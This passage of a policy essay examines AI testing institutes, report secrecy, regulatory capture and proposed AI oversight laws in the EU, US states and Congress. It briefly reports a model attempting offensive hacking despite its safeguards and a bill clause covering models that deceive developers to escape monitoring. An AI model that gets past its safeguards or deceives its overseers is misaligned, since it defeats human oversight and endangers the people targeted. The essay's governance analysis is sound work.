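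The security explanation does not fit well with the choice of models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking, and that it had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot was about to release the weights, after which nobody could withdraw them. If those findings were safe to publish, a similar summary about an American model that its developer can still repair should usually be safe to publish too.

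The text of the same report gives results for American models without naming them. The most capable ones completed an average of 28.5 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, and the two most reliable finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI had already published a six-in-ten result for Mythos, so readers can easily guess that it is one of the two. UK AISI also discusses the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name.

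It can be reasonable to treat American models differently, because some were unreleased and developers had shared information about them in confidence. The government might also want time to use a model's abilities for defence before publicizing them. But the halt also protected developers from embarrassment, whether or not anyone intended it to. No public evidence shows that a developer asked for it, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the news broke. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the halt is therefore not evidence of capture, although it destroyed much of the evidence a later investigator would need.

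Developers' own documents don't fill the gap. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI but none found by CAISI, the American tester. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have found weaknesses that nobody was free to mention.

The White House also withheld its rules for testing AI models. It finished a voluntary testing framework in August, but the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and got 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September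 agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What an institute should keep secret

A full test report on a dangerous model could contain prompts that defeat its safeguards or steps toward a weapon. An institute should withhold those, as the Kimi K3 report did. Even a severity grade alone can do harm if criminals use it to choose which model to attack before the developer has repaired it. That risk is a reason to delay publishing the grade, but the reason weakens once the model is repaired.

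Reports may also contain trade secrets, such as how a developer's safety monitors work. US federal employees commit a crime if they reveal trade secrets without legal authority, so a federal evaluator can't publish them just because they decide the public interest comes first. But companies can stretch the category to cover results that merely make them look bad. The design of a safeguard may be a trade secret, but that doesn't make it a trade secret that the safeguard failed in eight of ten attempts.

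Candour is the hardest of these concerns to judge. ACUS notes that in some fields people will share essential information only in private, and a developer that expects its engineers' remarks to be published will send lawyers instead. Evaluators may also argue less freely with each other if outsiders will read the transcript.

In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that verbatim records of their meetings existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones before and after the change. After it, the newer members came better prepared and used more data, but they engaged less with their colleagues and were more willing to conform when the committee discussed its decision. The researchers judged the net effect on the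 quality of information to be positive. An institute can avoid most of the risk to open discussion by publishing its conclusions and reasons while keeping its internal arguments private for some years.

### Partial remedies

**A fixed publication date** would stop an institute from burying a report by leaving it unfinished. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. No American developer stood to gain much from that delay. A fixed date would make delays from ordinary indecision rarer, so a missed deadline would be better evidence of capture.

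Software security has used such deadlines for years. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker repairs it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can update. Ashish Arora and three colleagues found in 2010 that publication made software makers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. AI developers can't always fully repair a weakness, so an institute might publish its severity on a fixed date and withhold the method for longer. The institute should also publish whatever the testers have concluded by then. If they had to agree on a final verdict first, they might settle for a mild one in the last week, as FDA reviewers seem to have approved some riskier drugs just before their deadlines.

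**A public list of tests** would show which results are missing, as FDA records did for antidepressants. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used those records to trace 74 studies. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and all but one of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the studies had worked, but by the FDA's judgment only 51 percent had. Turner's team could calculate the lower figure only because the FDA's records included the unpublished studies.

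An institute's list could give the model, the dates, the subjects tested, and whether the report is public, delayed or withheld, with a reason. The institute could add each model on the day of its release to protect launch plans. A reader would then know that CAISI had tested a particular American model and published nothing, but not whether the result was good or bad.

**A log of the edits developers request** could be very short. An entry might record that a developer asked for two factual corrections, one deletion for security reasons and one softer conclusion, and that the institute accepted all but the last. Such an entry would reveal no secrets but would let readers see whether an institute often softened its conclusions. The log has to include requests made by phone, and it can't show what evaluators left out of the first draft.

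**Confidential reports to legislators** would give the full findings to someone outside the executive. A workable form is to pair them with a public version that leaves out the secret material. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to models, "with a classified annex if necessary". Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, publishes its reports with sensitive passages blanked out.

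An institute worried about pressure from the White House would be safer reporting to both legislators and an inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American department. Legislators may be unable to tell the public about secrets they learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but he could not give details, and the public found out from a leak two years later. Committee members also meet developers' lobbyists and rarely have the staff to judge a technical report. An inspector general has investigators and a right to see the department's files. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

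**Protected channels for staff** matter because evaluators are often the only people who know that a report has changed. Most American federal employees have legal protection if they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. That protection might not cover an evaluator who reports that a risk rated "moderate" should have been rated "serious".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for technical disagreements. An employee files a "differing professional opinion", a panel of colleagues reviews it, and a senior manager decides. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The commission rejected his argument, and its managers may well have been right. But Peck's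 objection and the reply became public, so outsiders could judge both. At the New York Fed, Carmen Segarra had no comparable record and relied on secret recordings. An objection procedure still depends on staff trusting it, and employees who hope to work for a developer have another reason to keep quiet.

### What needs a developer's consent

Some of these measures concern only how an institute runs itself, while others involve information it may have promised to protect. The confidentiality terms are unpublished, so the right-hand column lists where a developer's consent is likely to matter.

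| Measure | What the institute could do alone | Where it may need the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Contact log | Record and publish its own staff's contacts | Contacts about an unreleased model |
| Conflicts of interest | Publish totals and recusals | None |
| Access terms | Publish its standard terms | Signed terms that are confidential |
| Fixed publication date | Apply it to open models and purchased access | Findings from confidential access |
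| List of tests | List tests of open models | Tests of closed models under an agreement |
| Log of edits | Publish the number and type of requests | The wording of a request |
| Reports to legislators | Send its own methods and general conclusions | Developer secrets, unless the law lets legislators see them |
| Objections from staff | Set up the procedure and keep the files | Publishing secrets contained in an objection |

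An institute that can act without the developer still needs its superiors' agreement if it is inside a government department. CAISI's superiors, for example, could stop its reports with an instruction. Evaluators can keep private records of contacts, edits and objections under almost any minister, and those records would remain available to a later inquiry.

The institute should seek consent for everything in the right-hand column when it negotiates an agreement, before either side knows what the tests will find. A developer that has just failed a test has a strong reason to refuse, but it would find it awkward to object to a 60-day publication date while publicly signing a partnership. Either side could also propose such a clause before an existing agreement comes up for renewal.

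## Legal rights to test models and inspect developers

A legislature can let an overseer test a model, read a company's records or question its staff without the company's consent. A developer that dislikes a report can then sue or lobby, but it can't end the testing in retaliation.

The decision rule used earlier for an institute's choice to publish gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a law guarantees access to the model, and only 30 percent of the value of access still depends on goodwill, such as engineers who answer questions quickly. If there is a 60 percent chance that the developer would withdraw that help for a year, the institute's expected loss from publishing falls from 0.54 to:

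0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16

A moderate finding worth 0.5 to the public, which the institute would have kept quiet under a voluntary agreement, is now worth publishing.

A legal right does less to close the gap in knowledge. The FAA had every power it needed over the Boeing 737 MAX, but its training officials didn't learn what MCAS could do. A legal right also doesn't change where officials hope to work next or whom they admire. The New York Fed's examiners had legal powers and desks inside the banks, but David Beim still found them too deferential.

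### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers over general-purpose models that neither Britain nor the United States has. An investigation could go through four steps:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The demand must give a purpose and a deadline.
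2. **Testing.** Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information was not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole EU. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code.
3. **Outside experts.** The Commission can appoint experts to run the evaluation. They must be independent of every AI developer.
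4. **Fines.** Under Article 101 a developer that refuses access, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be:

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million

That is enough to make refusal unattractive, though a company might still risk it to hide something that would cost more.

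The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who must publish declarations of their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The office doesn't have to act on the alert, but an official who ignored the danger would be disregarding a recorded warning from the panel.

These powers suit investigations better than routine testing before launch. The AI Office can use them to check compliance only after it has asked for information and found it insufficient. The Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that the office could demand a model that a developer had released only to selected American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Article 92 also gives no power to ENISA, which had to negotiate for access to the earlier Mythos 5.

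The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine so far. Four months is a short time for a new enforcer, and the Commission does not have to announce requests for information. Developers may also be answering informal questions because formal ones could follow. Outsiders could not distinguish this from reluctance to use the powers. The Commission could make the difference easier to see by publishing how many requests it makes and how many evaluations it opens each year, without naming the companies.

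### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these measures gives state officials a right to test a model.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish the results of their own risk assessments and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may redact what they publish to protect intellectual property. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that they report some information only to the government, including summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California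 State Senate's press release on the law. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois followed with SB 315.

SB 53 holds developers to their own published commitments. A developer that promises a thorough test and skips it has broken the law, but one that promises very little can comply easily. Developers have little to gain by capturing the state's officials, who make few judgements about whether a model is safe. The developer has already made those judgements in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore considers transparency insufficient as a national standard. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls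 transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Both views could be right. Published frameworks give outsiders something to check a company against, and a later law can add a tester. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which matters more when no official can inspect the company.

### Voluntary review under the June 2026 order

Federal review of new models is voluntary under the June 2026 executive order, and the government has no statutory right to test developers' models. But it can hurt developers in other ways. It has restricted exports of some models and vetted the partners who receive others.

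Capture is hard to detect when officials act informally, because no law requires them to write down a finding and a favour to a developer leaves no more trace than a threat. In September, 20 organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, told the Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

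### Three federal proposals

Congress has been moving toward compulsory testing since the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its definition of a reportable incident excluded models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, whose definition included such deception. It would override state law on only three subjects, but with no expiry date. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

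In early December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a rival bill, the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of another, the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current versions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three and finds that none would override stronger state laws.

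| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required for each release | Set by the government, and binding |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

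Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress.

All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. The department's testing centre already has both testing and promotion as its job. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal placed the regulator in the Energy Department instead. That would separate AI testing from trade promotion, although the Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional role.

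The choice between private and government testers depends partly on how many developers there are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But it warns that the testing centre's capacity limits how well a rule requiring tests before release can be enforced. A centre with a $10 million budget could not place evaluators in five companies and keep up with every launch. It would have to delay models or approve them without adequate testing, and the companies would press it to approve them.

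Evaluators stationed inside a developer would see the most but also be the most exposed to cultural capture, because they would eat lunch with the engineers whose work they judge, much as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do. It would therefore be more important under the SAFE draft than under the other two bills to rotate evaluators and have a second team outside the building recheck their results.

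Most of SAFE's measures would also take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. Developers would have those months to lobby over the detailed rules, and they would have more staff to do it than anyone else.

### Independence rules in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a legislature might try to keep private testers independent. The Act's strictest duties apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the developer is adequately controlling catastrophic risks.

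A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license each verifier after finding it independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost that independence. Verifiers would report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would set the details by regulation within 180 days.

The developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If the developer limited access, the verifier would have to describe the limits in its report. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is a useful safeguard because the developer would have no official chance to soften the report before the government saw it. Within 30 days,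 the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. This resembles the repeat checks in the Gujarat experiment, except that those were random and routine rather than ordered at an official's discretion.

A verifier would normally lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put criticism in writing. Some might list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

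The text has several gaps:

- **Choice and payment.** The developer chooses its verifier. The bill bans payments that depend on the result for a separate annual compliance audit, but leaves payment of verifiers to later regulations.
- **Liability.** Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, with clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation, but not its money.
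- **Secrecy.** The assessment reports and supporting material that the government holds would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would depend on the redacted copies.
- **Officials' next jobs.** The bill adds no cooling-off period for the Under Secretary's staff. Under ordinary federal law, most could join a developer the day after they left.
- **Political control.** The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the text gives the post no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

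The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent and what threatened their independence. It could not overrule anyone, but it would be the only body in the scheme whose job was to look for capture.

Under FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewals would require new findings. Orders would take effect at once, and a court could review only the final order. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead have required the government to persuade a court first. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days.

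This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an informal order issued on that ground. The rule would protect companies from arbitrary treatment and force officials to make decisions in a form that investigators could examine. But officials could still avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as export control.

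### Higher stakes

Stronger powers make capture more rewarding. In the earlier example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, a damaging finding cost the developer $50 million, so it could afford to offer an official up to $40 million to hide it. If the finding could lead to a 90-day suspension costing $500 million, the same arithmetic gives:

$500 million ÷ 1.25 = $400 million

One reply is to increase the number of people who would have to stay silent about a risk. Under FRONTIER, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive such referrals. A developer that had won over the Secretary would still have to worry about the verifier and any attorney general who had opted in, such as California's. This matters because the July text requires the Secretary to explain an order to Congress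 but not a decision to do nothing, which a captured Secretary would be more likely to make.

Governments can also give developers less reason to fight a finding by limiting the scope or duration of the order that follows. FRONTIER would allow an order that covered only certain users or uses, or that applied only until the developer added a safeguard. Under such an order, a developer might lose one feature for two weeks.

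Even if capture became more common, the stronger system might still be better. Suppose voluntary testing prevents $100 million of harm in a good year and nothing in a captured year, and one year in ten is captured. Its average benefit is $90 million. Suppose compulsory testing prevents $300 million in a good year, but four years in ten are captured. The average is then:

0.6 × $300 million = $180 million

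The compulsory system would lose its advantage only if each year of capture also caused more than $225 million of damage, perhaps by keeping a rival's safer model off the market. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides need to argue about: the risk of capture, how much more harm a strong overseer can prevent, and how much damage it could do if captured.

### Licences and newcomers

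Licensing can keep out new competitors, as it did for decades when airlines needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board. MONITOR comes closest to that model, since a developer would need approval before each release. If preparing an application cost $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

Legislators can exempt smaller companies, as FRONTIER does with its revenue and spending thresholds. But a small company could still build a dangerous model, particularly as training gets cheaper. The July text also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but never lower them, so developers just above a threshold would have a strong reason to lobby for raising it by arguing that it was out of date. That would be corrosive capture, in which companies escape a rule rather than use it to exclude others.

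A licensing authority should also publish how many applications it receives, how long it takes to decide each one, and how often it refuses newcomers compared with established developers. The airline board's record of 79 applications and no approvals was persuasive because people could count the applications and approvals. Licences for verifiers deserve the same scrutiny, because if only two firms could get one, developers would be paying those two for years.

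### Help that a law can't compel

Developers have given AISI things that no law required them to share, including versions of models without guardrails and details of how their safeguards work. If the law required access, a company might provide only what the law listed and send every question to its lawyers. Testers with a legal right to the model might then lose the help of engineers who could tell them where to look.

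Ayres and Braithwaite's work on regulation suggests that an inspector can cooperate with a company day to day and keep its legal power in reserve for when cooperation fails. The EU AI Act allows this by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal demand. Developers would still benefit from free expert testing, and those that wanted a good reputation would still have reason to give more than the law required.

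Companies have not always shared generously when cooperation was voluntary, as AISI found in the months after the Bletchley Park summit. A legal minimum would matter most for companies that hold back. To limit box-ticking, the law should describe what testers need to find out, such as whether the safeguards work on the version to be released, and let them ask for whatever that requires, because a fixed list of documents would soon be out of date.

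### Countries without many developers

Most leading developers are American, so a country such as Britain might struggle to enforce an access law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator for the most advanced AI development, but notes that the UK lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A developer could respond to a British demand by launching late in Britain or not at all. In 2024, Meta similarly withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unclear regulation.

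Britain has some leverage over developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers there, and the government could make access to models a condition of public contracts. The EU can threaten developers with fines based on worldwide turnover, and few would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid a test. A smaller country could gain some of this leverage by agreeing to share access and results with the EU.

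None of this would help much if the US government told American developers not to share, as it did in September. A company can't obey both a British law that requires access and an American order that forbids it, and it would probably obey the government that could harm it more. Only an agreement between the two governments would solve that. A British statute might make such an agreement easier to get, because ministers could tell Washington that access was a legal requirement, not a favour. But it might also provoke the US government, which already resents foreign rules on American technology.
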